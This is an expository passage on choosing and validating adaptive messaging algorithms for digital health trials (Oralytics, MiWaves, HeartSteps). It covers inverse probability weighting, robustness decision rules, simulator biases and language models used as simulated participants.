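Drug companies object that the draft E20 guideline makes an adaptive design harder to justify than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). For the reasons given above, that difference seems reasonable where only simulation can show that the error rate is acceptable. It is harder to defend for well-understood designs, such as a trial that may stop early under a standard rule. According to E20, a carefully planned rule of this kind may add very little uncertainty.

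Both documents concern drugs, so a team testing a messaging app does not have to follow them, but it faces the same statistical problems if it wants to report that its messages work.

### When the algorithm's model is wrong

Digital health teams often deliberately use a simple model of the reward, but after the trial they may want conclusions that hold even if that model was wrong. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, study how to draw such conclusions from data collected by a contextual bandit.

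One difficulty is that the algorithm changes which contexts appear under each action. Suppose people are free half the time and busy half the time. After a message, the average reward is 10 for free people and 4 for busy people, so messaging everyone would give an average of 7. If the algorithm sends messages with probability 0.8 to free people and 0.2 to busy people, four fifths of the messages go to free people, and the average reward after a message is 8.8.

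Inverse probability weighting, also used in off-policy evaluation, corrects this by dividing each record by the probability of the action the algorithm took. Each message to a free person counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each message to a busy person counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. With 100 decisions for each group, the 80 messages to free people and the 20 to busy people have equal total weights of 100, and the weighted average is 7.

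The weights also affect how much the estimate varies, which can make confidence intervals unreliable when the model is wrong. Suppose the probability of messaging busy people settles near 0.2 in half of all repeated trials and near 0.02 in the other half. When it settles near 0.02, a few records with a weight of about 50 dominate the estimate. Across all trials, the estimates then follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution instead of a bell curve. The usual 95% confidence interval assumes a bell curve, so it may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

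Guo and Xu show that LinUCB, a widely used upper confidence bound algorithm with a linear reward model, can be unstable in this way. Its behaviour usually settles down when the linear model is correct, but when the model is wrong, the algorithm can keep oscillating or settle in different places in different runs, and more data may not help. Guo and Xu also prove that their weighted estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples if the weights settle in a suitable sense.

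They also identify two features that make an algorithm more likely to settle. One is exploration that doesn't depend closely on a reward model that may be wrong, as in a bandit that ignores context. The other is a smooth rule for turning estimates into probabilities, like the S-shaped curves in Oralytics and MiWaves. Limits on the probabilities also help. MiWaves' limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, keep any record's weight from exceeding 5.

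The confidence intervals were reliable in simulations, including one based on data from the first HeartSteps trial. However, the theory assumes that contexts and responses come from the same distribution throughout, so it does not cover people who tire of messages or change their habits. It also describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, whereas a MiWaves participant has 60. A team planning to use this analysis would need to run it in its own simulated environments with drift and count how often the intervals contain the effect set in the simulator.

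## Choosing an algorithm from the results

Designers can rule out candidate algorithms by their error rates and power, but they usually choose among the rest by reward. After a sweep, they have a table with a row for each candidate, a column for each environment variant and a summary of the simulated rewards in each cell. They have to decide what to summarize, and how to choose a candidate when different ones do best in different variants.

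### What to measure in each variant

One formula is enough to define the three reward summaries that Trella and colleagues use. Let $R_{i,t}$ be the reward of person $i$ at decision point $t$, in a simulated trial of $N$ people with $T$ decision points each. Person $i$'s average over the first $t_0$ decision points is

$$m_i(t_0) = \frac{R_{i,1} + R_{i,2} + \dots + R_{i,t_0}}{t_0}.$$

The mean reward is the average of $m_i(T)$ over all $N$ people, and the summary for the worst-off quarter is the 25th percentile of the same values. The early reward is the average of $m_i(t_0)$ over all $N$ people, for some $t_0$ before the end of the trial. Trella and colleagues then average each summary over all the simulated trials.

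Gazi and colleagues suggest using the mean when the aim is to help people on average, and a low percentile when the team also wants to help people who resist treatment. They recommend using the early reward when a trial may stop early or people may lose interest. Suppose one algorithm earns 80 at every decision point, while a slower learner earns 70 at each of the first 40 and 85 at each of the remaining 100. The slower learner averages 80.7 over all 140 decision points, so it does better if everyone stays. If a fifth of the participants leave after 40 decision points, the two algorithms collect the same total reward, and if more leave, the slower learner collects less.

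Results for the worst-off quarter of users can be measured by their average or by the 25th percentile. The MiWaves team averages the total rewards of everyone in the lowest quarter. This average falls if the few people at the very bottom stop using the app altogether, while the 25th percentile stays the same.

Gazi and colleagues average each simulated person's reward over all the trials before taking the percentile, which works only if the same people appear in every trial. Suppose people's average rewards have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 30, so the 25th percentile is about 60. If each of 100 trials draws new people, the average for "person 12" combines the rewards of 100 unrelated people. These averages have a standard deviation of only 3 and a 25th percentile of 78, which hides the people who do badly.

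### Testing every candidate on the same simulated people

One candidate algorithm can beat another because it is better or because it happened to get easier simulated people. Designers can reduce this luck by testing every candidate with the same random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so every candidate can face the same people with the same good and bad days. Most of the luck then cancels when the designers subtract one candidate's result from another's.

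Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a candidate's result between trials, $M$ the number of trials, and $\rho$ the correlation between two candidates' results in matching trials. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{M}}.$$

In the 2022 Oralytics sweep, $\sigma$ was about 6 seconds and $M$ was 100. With separate seeds, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error of the difference between two candidates is 0.85 seconds, which is larger than the best candidate's half-second lead. If shared seeds raised $\rho$ to 0.9, the standard error would fall to 0.27 seconds. Separate seeds would need ten times as many trials to match that. Gazi and colleagues recommend running many seeds and reporting confidence intervals. With shared seeds, the useful interval is for the difference within matching trials, because sharing seeds doesn't reduce the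 uncertainty in each candidate's own average.

To compare two algorithms in the same simulated world, the program needs separate random number generators for the people, their contexts, the noise in their rewards, the missing data and the algorithm's own choices. With one seeded generator for everything, an extra random number used by one algorithm would shift every later draw, and the two simulated worlds would differ. For the algorithm's choices, the program can draw a number between 0 and 1 at each decision point and send a message if the number is below the algorithm's probability of sending one. If two algorithms with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 share these draws, they act differently 10% of the time. With separate draws, they would act differently 46% of the time.

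### Three meanings of robustness

Designers want an algorithm that is robust, but they use the word in different senses. Let $r(a,v)$ be the reward of algorithm $a$ in variant $v$, and $V$ the number of variants. Algorithm $a$ may be robust because:

- it has a high average over the variants, $\frac{1}{V}\sum_v r(a,v)$;
- its worst result is tolerable, so that $\min_v r(a,v)$ is above a floor that the team set beforehand;
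- its ranking does not change, so that for every other candidate $b$ the difference $r(a,v)-r(b,v)$ has the same sign in every variant.

A candidate can rank first in every variant and still earn low rewards in one of them, if the other candidates earn even less.

Only two of the six Oralytics candidates ever swapped places in the ranking between the four variants, the Poisson model that learned from each person separately and the linear model with groups of four. The same was true of the 25th percentile. The fully pooled linear model came first every time, so it also had the best average and the best worst case, and the team did not need a rule for resolving conflicts.

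If one algorithm beats another in every simulated variant, robustness measures based on the average, the worst case or regret will all favour it. Measures based only on spread may not, because an algorithm that scores 40 in every variant has no spread and may still be the worst choice. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven measures for decisions such as how to supply a city with water, and its conclusion that they will all agree when one option wins in every scenario is therefore too broad.

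### When different candidates win in different variants

The following table is invented. It gives the rewards of three algorithms in three variants, along with three ways of scoring each row:

| | Weak effect | Strong effect | Fading effect | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 90 | 50 | 62.7 | 48 | 10 |
| B | 54 | 70 | 60 | 61.3 | 54 | 20 |
| C | 51 | 82 | 54 | 62.3 | 51 | 8 |

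An algorithm's regret is the gap between its result and the best candidate's result in the same variant. For example, C's regret in the strong variant is 90 − 82 = 8.

The best average belongs to A. Choosing by a plain average follows what decision theorists call Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. The maximin rule, which McPhail and colleagues credit to Abraham Wald (1950), chooses the algorithm with the best worst result, which is B. The minimax regret rule, from Leonard Savage (1951), chooses the algorithm with the smallest largest regret:

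$$\min_a\ \max_v\ \Big[\max_b r(b,v) - r(a,v)\Big].$$

This gives C, which never wins a column but is never far behind.

Leonid Hurwicz (1953) proposed a compromise that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. The team chooses the weights, giving the worst result more weight the more pessimistic it is. In this table, A scores highest if the worst result's weight is below 0.73, C if it is between 0.73 and 0.8, and B if it is above 0.8.

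### What each rule assumes

In the plain average, each variant has a probability of one third. The designers can check how much this matters by varying the probability of a strong effect and splitting the rest equally between the other two variants. A has the highest expected reward if the probability of a strong effect is above 30%, B if it is below 27%, and C only in between. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether that probability is above or below about 30%, which behavioural scientists can discuss.

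The maximin and minimax regret rules need no probabilities, but they depend heavily on which variants the team includes. Suppose someone adds an extreme variant in which most people delete the app in the first week, and A, B and C score 10, 9 and 8. Or suppose the extra variant has a very strong effect, and they score 200, 120 and 170. A third possibility is that someone adds a near copy of the fading variant. The choices would be:

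| | Original three | Mass deletion added | Very strong effect added | Fading effect counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | A | A | A | B |
| Maximin | B | A | B | B |
| Minimax regret | C | C | A | C |

With mass deletion added, the maximin choice depends on a one-point difference in a variant where the algorithm hardly matters. That variant doesn't affect minimax regret, but adding one with a very strong effect changes its choice because the gaps between candidates are large there. Duplicating variants changes only the average. This matters in practice because four of the nine MiWaves variants have a fading effect, so a plain average over them would give fading a probability of 44%, although nobody had estimated that probability.

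The minimax regret choice can also change when a team adds a poor candidate. Suppose a fourth algorithm, D, scores 30, 100 and 35. Its largest regret is 25, which is too high for it to be chosen. But it raises the best score in the strong variant to 100, which increases C's largest regret to 18 and leaves A's at 10, so the choice moves from C to A. The average and maximin rules avoid this because they score each algorithm separately.

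### The argument over worst-case rules

The case for worst-case rules is strongest under deep uncertainty, when people can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. Any probabilities would then be invented, and an average based on them would look more precise than it is. The severity of failure also matters. McPhail and colleagues recommend more caution when a city could run out of water than when a project to restore a stream could fail. A health app's algorithm that could drive vulnerable people away from treatment also deserves more caution.

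One objection to a maximin rule is that it discards most of the sweep. In the Oralytics results, every candidate had its lowest average in the variant with different effects and no drift, so a maximin rule would have ignored the other three variants. The worst variant is often one where the treatment barely works and the candidates hardly differ, so simulation error can determine which candidate ranks first. Regret is a better basis for choosing in that case because it measures how much reward is lost through the choice of algorithm.

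Designers of health apps usually have some idea which simulated environments are more realistic. The Oralytics team expected messages to have small effects, and the MiWaves team had data from a similar app whose messages had no clear benefit. Either team could reasonably have judged a strong effect less likely than a weak one. Ignoring such knowledge when choosing an algorithm can lead to a worse choice than weighting the environments by rough probabilities.

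Robust decision making is a less extreme alternative, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for long-term policy. Analysts use it to find options that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. They simulate each option in many futures, search for the conditions that make it fail, improve it and repeat. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert still describes the aim as better decisions instead of better predictions.

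Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. They simulated each policy under 1,611 combinations of parameter values, which stood in for a much larger space, and measured its regret in each. They also mapped which policy was best under different probabilities. The combination did better than the tax alone when high damage from climate change was at least moderately likely and so was an economy that departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The 30% threshold in the invented example is a small version of such a map.

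The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the idea that people under deep uncertainty should seek satisfactory results in as many futures as possible. They worry that a measure of robustness may amount to a probability, although they think this objection may have an answer. In the invented table, with a floor of 52, B is satisfactory in all three variants, C in two and A in one. This illustrates the worry, because counting variants gives the same answer as assigning each one a probability of one third. The result also depends on the floor. At 75, A and C each pass in one variant and B passes in none.

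They also suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like. Each future is treated as a voter who approves every satisfactory option. The comparison gives a reason to count satisfactory results, but someone still has to decide which futures to include.

For a messaging app whose mistakes are mostly mild, a weighted average with a floor for the worst-off people seems a better default than maximin. The team should show the weights at which its choice would change. *How robust is a robust policy?*, a comparison of five robustness measures in European energy policy, recommends using several measures and reporting the average separately from the spread. Improving an algorithm and testing it again may help more than any decision rule. Since A loses when the effect is weak or fades, its designers could add a penalty for each message or give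 recent data more weight, then check whether it still does well when the effect is strong.

### How the MiWaves team chose

The MiWaves team settled one design choice at a time. The 24 versions in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* differed in whether they used full pooling or a mixed-effects model, which of three reward models they used, how steep the S-shaped curve was, and how often they updated two sets of estimates. These were half of the 48 possible combinations. The sweep simulated about 778 million decisions across the nine variants.

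In each trial, the team calculated the average and median total reward per person, both for everyone and for the quarter with the lowest totals. It then compared versions of the algorithm that differed in only one respect and looked for settings that won consistently. This criterion is robustness in the sense of a stable ranking, and it does not require assigning probabilities to the variants, but it cannot settle a tie. Updating everything daily did about as well as updating the message effects daily and the variance estimates weekly, and the team chose the mixed schedule. In one case, the team also kept a more flexible reward model that scored slightly lower.

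The choice of curve shows what a consistent winner can leave out. The probability of sending a message when the estimated effect is $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + 5\,e^{-Bx/0.95}},$$

where 0.95 is the standard deviation of the noise in the reward. The algorithm averages this over its uncertainty about $x$. The steeper curve, which scored higher both for everyone and for the lowest quarter, has $B = 20$, and the shallower one has $B = 10$.

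If the algorithm knew the effect exactly, the steeper curve would win whatever the effect was, because it sends more of the helpful messages and fewer of the harmful ones. For a standardized effect of −0.1, for example, it sends a message 22% of the time, compared with 24% for the shallower curve. Agreement among the nine variants is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The more informative result is that the steeper curve still won when the estimates were noisy, even though it magnifies their errors. The team tried only two levels of steepness, so an even steeper curve might have scored higher.

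The steeper curve produces less balanced data for later analysis. For an effect of 0.15, it gives each person about 1.8 standard deviations more reward over 60 decision points, but the analysis needs about 15% more decisions to estimate the effect equally well. For an effect of 0.3, the analysis needs 32% more. All four metrics measure reward, so this drawback did not appear in the results. If the team had added statistical power as a fifth metric, it would have had to weigh power against reward.

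## How far simulated results can be trusted

A sweep shows how candidate algorithms perform with simulated people. To conclude that the winner will also do well with real people, designers have to rely on four premises:

1. The variants cover the coming trial, so that at least one of them resembles it in the respects that affect the choice.
2. The form of the simulator does not favour one of the candidates.
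3. The metric measures what the team wants to improve.
4. Nobody picked the variants, or the results to publish, to suit a candidate.

Running more simulated trials reduces only random error, so it does not make any of these premises more likely to hold. If all four hold, the winning algorithm will probably do better than the rejected candidates, but it may still do little good if the treatment is weak.

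### Gaps between the variants and the trial

Gazi and colleagues point out that only data from the coming trial can truly validate a simulator. Those data arrive too late to help choose that trial's algorithm, so designers have to look for gaps in the simulator beforehand. One common gap comes from leaving some people out of it.

SARA, the study behind the MiWaves simulator, surveyed participants about their cannabis use at the end of each week. If someone skipped the survey, their use was unknown for all seven days, and this affected 1,147 of the 2,100 person-days. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that the team removed everyone with more than 20 undetermined days out of 30, which reduced the 70 participants to 42, and then dropped 435 of the remaining 1,260 evenings because a value was missing. Most of those removed must have skipped several weekly surveys, and the MiWaves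 reward depends mainly on completing check-ins, so the simulated participants are probably more engaged than the real ones.

SARA logged everyone's app use and daily survey completion, so the removed participants' rewards were known. Only the cannabis reports had large gaps. The team could have kept these people and treated their cannabis use as unknown, though this would have made the context less realistic. In the *reBandit* experiments, which used the same 42 people, the average reward was about 2.1 out of 3 per decision point. To reach that average, simulated participants must have completed roughly 76% to 86% of their check-ins.

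The team did adjust for one known difference. MiWaves would recruit people who use cannabis at least three times a week, which SARA did not require, so the team multiplied the recorded amounts by 1.5. This made simulated use heavier but no more frequent, because days without use stayed at zero. People had used cannabis on only 18% of the SARA days with a known amount, whereas someone who uses it on three separate days a week does so on 43% of days. The team also filled gaps with each person's averages, which will have added some days of use. Recent cannabis use is one of the algorithm's three context features, so its two values probably occurred in the wrong proportions in the sweep.

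Data from the Oralytics trial can be compared with the studies behind its simulators. The team built its 2022 simulator from ROBAS 2. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they built the final one from a later study, ROBAS 3, whose toothbrush also recorded pressure. With the pressure data, they could use a quality score, defined as seconds of brushing minus seconds with too much pressure, capped at 180.

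| | ROBAS 2 | ROBAS 3 | Oralytics trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 31 | 72 |
| Days per person | 28 | 90 | 70 |
| Messages | None | None | Chosen by the algorithm |
| Windows without brushing | 38% | 53% | 48% |
| Average per window (seconds) | 86 (duration) | 63 (quality) | 69 (quality) |

People in the trial skipped brushing more often than those in ROBAS 2 but less often than those in ROBAS 3. The six-second gap between the last two columns does not measure the effect of the messages, because the two groups were made up of different people.

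Recruitment was also slower than in the 2022 sweep, which added four people a week. The trial enrolled about five every two weeks. With ten-week stays, that puts about 25 people in the study at once instead of 40, so the algorithm received data from about 350 decisions a week instead of 560. The team had corrected the expected rate before the trial began.

A mismatch between simulated and real people matters only if it changes which candidate algorithm performs best. If simulated people skip 53% of brushing windows and real people skip 48%, the error affects every candidate similarly. Leaving out a group of disengaged people is more serious because it could change how much pooling data across people helps. Designers cannot always tell these cases apart by reasoning alone, but they can add a variant of the simulation with the suspected mismatch and see whether the ranking changes.

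### Simulators that favour a candidate

In the MiWaves sweep, the simplest reward model, which assumes that a message has the same effect in every context, performed better than the more complex ones. The team attributed this to the simulated people being built on the same assumption.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect differed between morning and evening in four of the nine variants. The algorithm's S-shaped curve and the lack of any penalty for sending messages probably also helped the simplest model. Suppose the effect is 0.15 standard deviations in the morning and 0.3 in the evening, and each algorithm's estimates are as accurate as its model allows. A model that includes the time of day sends messages with probability 0.68 in the morning and 0.79 in the evening, for an average gain of 0.170 standard deviations per decision. The simplest model estimates a single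 effect of 0.225, sends with probability 0.77 at both times, and gains 0.173.

The simplest model performs best because it overestimates the benefit of morning messages, and sending more of them increases the reward whenever messages help and carry no penalty. If morning messages instead lowered the reward by 0.15, the model that includes time of day would gain 0.103 per decision and the simplest model 0.036. No MiWaves variant was designed to include such a reversal, so the sweep was very unlikely to show a benefit from the richer models.

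The team chose the richest model anyway, with every combination of context features, because it reduced reward only slightly. The loss was small partly because the algorithm's prior (its starting beliefs about the weights) keeps most of the extra terms close to zero until the data support larger values. Choosing this model is a reasonable precaution, but the team tested only how much reward it loses, not its benefit. They did check that the algorithm could detect a message effect despite the cautious prior, but they used a fully pooled version and a strong effect that was the same in every context. That check does not show whether the deployed version could detect an effect that depends on engagement or cannabis use, which is the reason to choose the richest model.

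A simulation can also favour a candidate algorithm through its settings. In the 2022 Oralytics sweep, Trella and colleagues set the noise in the linear reward model to the variance in the ROBAS 2 data, which they also used to build the simulated people. In a live trial, nobody knows this value in advance. They suggest that this setting may explain why the linear model did about as well as the zero-inflated Poisson model, which they had expected to fit brushing times better.

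### Priors and simulators built from the same data

The same problem is more serious when a team uses one dataset for both the simulator and the algorithm's prior. Suppose a team estimates the effect of a message from 825 old records, half of them with a message. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. If the team centres the algorithm's prior on this estimate and also uses it as the true effect in the simulator, the prior's centre is exactly right in the simulation. In the trial, it will typically be off by about 0.07, even if the new participants come from the same population. That is a large error if the true effect is 0.15.

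In the Oralytics team's early simulations, ROBAS 2 supplied both the prior and the simulator, and the algorithms "did not need to learn much" to perform well. Such simulations cannot show which candidate learns fastest. They also make informative priors look safer than they are, because no simulated trial contradicts them. For the published simulations, the team used priors they considered uninformative, and left open how to build realistic simulators and informative priors from so little data.

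Gazi and colleagues recommend splitting the data, using one part to build the simulator and the other to choose the prior and any other settings. This removes the circularity, but halving a dataset makes the standard error of each estimate about 40% larger. Splitting ROBAS 2 would leave 16 people in each half.

For the final design, Trella and colleagues built the simulator from ROBAS 3 and the prior from a separate study, the Oralytics pilot, which had data on nine people. They considered building a second simulator from the pilot but decided against it because nine people were too few. The pilot also lasted only 35 days, so a simulator built from it would have had to extrapolate to the second half of a 70-day trial. The simulator and the prior are not completely separate, because the pilot also set how often simulated people open the app, but the overlap is small.

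MiWaves used SARA data both to build its simulated environment and to set the algorithm's prior. This did less harm than it might have, because none of the message terms in the SARA regression differed significantly from zero and the team set their prior means to zero. The algorithm therefore began each simulated trial with good information about people's ordinary engagement but none about whether messages help.

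### When the metric is the problem

An algorithm can perform as the simulations predicted and still fail to help if the team optimized the wrong outcome. MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use, but its reward measures engagement with the app, on the assumption that more engagement leads to less use. The simulator cannot test this assumption because it replays each person's cannabis use from the processed SARA records. Messages do not affect that use, so it is the same under all 24 candidate algorithms.

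The second version of HeartSteps had a similar problem. Its algorithm aimed to increase steps in the 30 minutes after a suggestion, but Gazi and colleagues now cite evidence that people's attitudes towards exercise predict long-term activity better than short bursts of walking do. A more accurate simulator of step counts would not have revealed this.

The Oralytics team scored its candidate algorithms on brushing quality, without the penalty for frequent messages that is part of the reward the algorithms learn from. This was sensible because the team was using the simulations to choose the size of the penalty, and scores that included different penalties would not have been comparable. But brushing quality reflects the burden of messages only if the simulator models that burden. In a simulator variant where frequent messages never make later ones less effective, a penalty can only lower the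 score.

### Choosing variants to suit a result

A team that runs many variants and reports a few can make almost any candidate look robust. Suppose two candidates are equally good overall, and each has an even chance of leading in any variant. If a team fixes four variants in advance, its preferred candidate will lead in all four about 6% of the time. If the team runs twelve variants and reports the four that look best for its candidate, it can show a lead in all four about 93% of the time.

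In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Samuel Pawel, Lucas Kook and Kelly Reeve invented a prediction method with no expected advantage over established ones. They then showed how easily questionable choices in the design and reporting of a simulation study could make it look superior. Their remedies include registering the simulation protocol in advance, encouraging comparisons by researchers with no stake in any of the methods, and sharing code and data.

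A team choosing an algorithm for its own trial has less reason to make one candidate look better than it is than a team promoting a new method, because it will have to use the algorithm it picks. The two roles can overlap. For example, the researchers who introduced reBandit also built the simulator in which it beat full pooling.

The Oralytics and MiWaves teams made their code public, and the MiWaves team also published a spreadsheet of its sweep results. Some details are still unclear. For example, the text of the 2022 Oralytics paper mentions eight variants, but its table and results include only four. The number eight is probably left over from an earlier draft, and a dated protocol would show whether it is.

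It is hard to preregister a sweep strictly, because designers learn from early runs which variants they need. Gazi and colleagues recommend specifying the purpose of each simulation in advance and recording every later change. A team can also explore freely at first, then fix the candidates, variants and metrics and run everything again with new random numbers. If it saves a few variants for that final run, it can check whether it has tuned the winning algorithm to the variants it already knew.

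### The Oralytics trial, simulated again

The main Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people. An engineering fault corrupted the data of seven, which left 72 for analysis. Trella and colleagues examined how the algorithm had performed and whether their main design decisions had been right. They left whether the prompts improved brushing to a separate, prespecified analysis.

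The 2022 sweep had not varied some of the conditions that arose in the trial. The service that ran the algorithm went down on four days, each time affecting 23 or 24 people. On other days it could not read its database or fetch data about app use. These faults affected 109 participant-days, or about 2% of the trial. To prepare for such faults, the team had the service produce each morning a schedule of decisions for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no update could follow the previous schedule. If the service could not build a schedule in the normal way, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5.

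To re-examine the choice of full pooling, the team built a new simulator from the trial's data. They fitted a zero-inflated Poisson model to each of the 72 people and had the simulated people join on the real start dates. They then ran 500 simulated trials with the deployed algorithm and 500 with a version that learned from each person separately. The simulator matches the trial's overall statistics well. In the simulated data, 47.3% of windows had no brushing, compared with 47.7% in the real data, and the average variance within a person was 3,866, compared with 3,883. The simulator does not reproduce individual sessions, which typically differed from the corresponding real ones by 79 seconds. All of these comparisons use the same data that the models were fitted to.

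Brushing quality averaged 69.72 seconds per window with full pooling and 69.38 with separate learning. The 0.35-second difference has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is real within the simulator, but it is only 0.5% of the total. At the 25th percentile, the values were 43.05 and 43.02, a difference within simulation error. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, but a more cautious reading is that it helped slightly and did no harm.

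The 2022 sweep predicted the direction of this result but not its size. With the same type of reward model, full pooling led by 4.1 to 5.6 seconds in the sweep, at least eleven times its lead here. One likely reason is that each simulated message in 2022 added about 40 seconds of brushing, so learning quickly mattered a lot. The deployed algorithm also had a better-scaled prior, which benefits separate learning the most. The outcome also changed from brushing duration to brushing quality.

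The new simulator has its own biases, which may point in opposite directions. Each person's model has 28 weights estimated from 140 brushing windows, so the simulated people probably differ more than the real ones do, which favours separate learning. But the team did not let prompts reduce anyone's brushing, because they considered such an effect nonsensical. As a result, prompts never improve some people's brushing while worsening others', the situation in which full pooling performs worst. The model also simulates each person's app use at random, at their own average rate, so a prompt never gets anyone to open the app.

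Before the trial, the algorithm was set to assume a noise variance of 3,878, which was very close to the average within-person variance of 3,883 during the trial. Trella and colleagues do not compare their pre-trial forecasts with the trial's results, so the comparisons here use figures from separate papers.

### Whether the algorithm learned

Trella and colleagues also asked whether the algorithm had learned anything during the trial. For a given context $s$, they followed the standardized predicted advantage of a prompt:

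$$\frac{f(s)^\top \mu_\beta}{\sqrt{f(s)^\top \Sigma_\beta\, f(s)}}.$$

$\mu_\beta$ and $\Sigma_\beta$ are the mean and covariance of the algorithm's beliefs about the effect weights after a weekly update. The formula divides the estimated effect by its uncertainty, so a value of 2 means the estimate is two standard deviations above zero.

In some contexts this value climbed steadily, as if the algorithm had discovered that prompts help. But such a pattern can also arise by chance, because the algorithm's decisions are random and early luck influences what it tries later. To separate the two explanations, the team used a resampling method that Ghosh, Kim and colleagues had introduced in *Did We Personalize?* (2024), with HeartSteps as its first case study. The version used for Oralytics has four steps:

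1. Fit a simulator to the trial's data.
2. Change it so that a prompt has no effect in the context of interest, while keeping the effects in other contexts close to the fitted ones.
3. Run the algorithm in this simulator 500 times and record the standardized advantage after every update.
4. Compare the real trial's values with the spread of the simulated ones.

The team did this for 16 contexts and highlighted three:

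| Context | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor recent brushing, prompts at 20% of recent decision points, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Probably real |
| Morning, nearly ideal recent brushing, prompts at 45%, app opened | Prompts do not help | Probably real |
| Morning, poor recent brushing, prompts at 45%, app not opened | Prompts help | Probably chance |

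Without the check, the last pattern would have been mistaken for learning. The result for the context in the middle row is also informative because it contradicts the pilot. The team used the pilot to build a prior in which a prompt adds 53 seconds if the person opened the app the day before, and nothing otherwise. This made the standardized advantage in that context about 0.9 before the trial supplied any data. The algorithm relied on the prior alone until the first update after the fifteenth person joined, which the team expected to take about six weeks. A sweep that gave the simulated people the same 53-second effect would have made this prior look excellent.

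The evidence for learning is limited because Trella and colleagues compared the real and simulated values by eye and did not report error rates. If 16 independent contexts each had a 5% chance of looking unusual when prompts had no effect, at least one would look unusual 56% of the time. The same five weights determine all 16 estimates, so the contexts are not independent and the true figure is probably lower.

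The simulator in which prompts are supposed to have no effect can also give them a positive average effect. The adjustment makes the effect zero at the midpoint of the study, but the model then replaces any negative effect with zero. If a person's adjusted effect rises steadily from −10 to +10 during the study, the replacement makes it zero in the first half and leaves it positive in the second, so it averages 2.5 over the whole study. The comparison is therefore somewhat too strict where prompts seem to help and too lenient where they seem useless.

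### What the other trials can show

The MiWaves pilot ran in spring 2024 with 122 participants, each for 30 days. It aimed to find out whether the app was feasible and acceptable to users. It was not set up to test whether the sweep had picked the best of the 24 candidates, which would take a second group of participants with a different algorithm. The team can still use the pilot's records to test the simulator, by comparing the real average reward with the predicted average of about 2.1 per decision point. A much lower real average would support the suspicion that the simulated people were too engaged.

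The HeartSteps team's ten-person test of a mixed-effects algorithm had no comparison group. Researchers are now using data from the second HeartSteps trial to help build the simulator for the next version. Gazi and colleagues regard such updates as the main safeguard against a poor simulator, because the team can correct errors found in one deployment before the next. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether each step they recommend improves the outcome.

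Re-simulation can estimate how the rejected candidates would have done, but it relies on a model. It therefore still depends on the four premises, though in a milder form because the data come from the right people and the right treatment. A live comparison with the runner-up would not need a model, but detecting a gap like the 0.35 seconds in Oralytics would take far more people than any of these trials enrolled.

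### Language models as simulated participants

A fitted simulator needs earlier data from similar people, and such data rarely include the new treatment. Some researchers therefore ask language models to play the participants. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) compared this approach with real results from 67 past marketing experiments at a large e-commerce service. Each experiment had measured how often customers clicked on each of two versions of a banner or similar content.

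For each experiment, the researchers gave a general-purpose language model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked it to predict whether each customer would click on each version. The standard errors were about 2.4 times smaller when every simulated customer saw both versions than when the customers were split into two groups. Real experiments can rarely show both versions to the same person, because seeing one may change how that person responds to the other.

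The simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of the experiments, compared with 50% for guessing. Hut and Masoero also sorted each experiment into launch, inconclusive or harmful, according to how likely the new version was to be better. The simulated and real categories matched in 41% of cases, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from the 33% expected by chance.

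The predicted effects were also far too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. The simulated customers responded much more decisively to small changes than real ones do. To correct this, Hut and Masoero first had the model predict clicks from before each experiment, when every customer saw the old version. They fitted an S-shaped curve that adjusted these predictions to match the real clicks, then applied it to the predictions for the experiment. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the experiments, making the typical error about nine times smaller.

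This improvement is less impressive than it seems. The correction learns how active people normally are, not how they respond to something new, so it mainly shrinks exaggerated effects. The real effects were small, so predicting no effect in every experiment would also have removed most of the error, but Hut and Masoero do not report that comparison. The correction also cannot be expected to fix the predictions in the 30% of experiments where the model got the direction of the effect wrong.

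Exaggerated effects would be especially misleading in a comparison of adaptive algorithms. If simulated people respond three times too strongly, an algorithm can learn from a ninth of the data it would need with real people. Algorithms that learn slowly would look adequate, and the advantage of pooling data across people would shrink. Getting the direction of an effect wrong is even worse, because the algorithm will seem to succeed in simulation by sending messages that put real people off.

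The model in this study also answers each question without memory of earlier ones. That suits a single banner, but not an app that sends messages for ten weeks, where people tire of prompts and change their habits. Designers would have to supply each simulated person's history, and these experiments don't show whether the simulated responses would then change as real people's do when they tire. All the simulated customers also came from one model and may share its errors, so a thousand of them can provide much less information than a thousand people.

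Hut and Masoero tested only clicks on marketing content in experiments that had already finished. In a new experiment, they would also have to predict which customers would see the content. They suggest using the simulations to discard likely failures before a live test, a use that requires only the direction of the effect to be right. They warn that this could filter out treatments that help people whom the model represents poorly, such as infrequent users. In a health app, those may be the same disengaged people who are missing from the fitted simulators.
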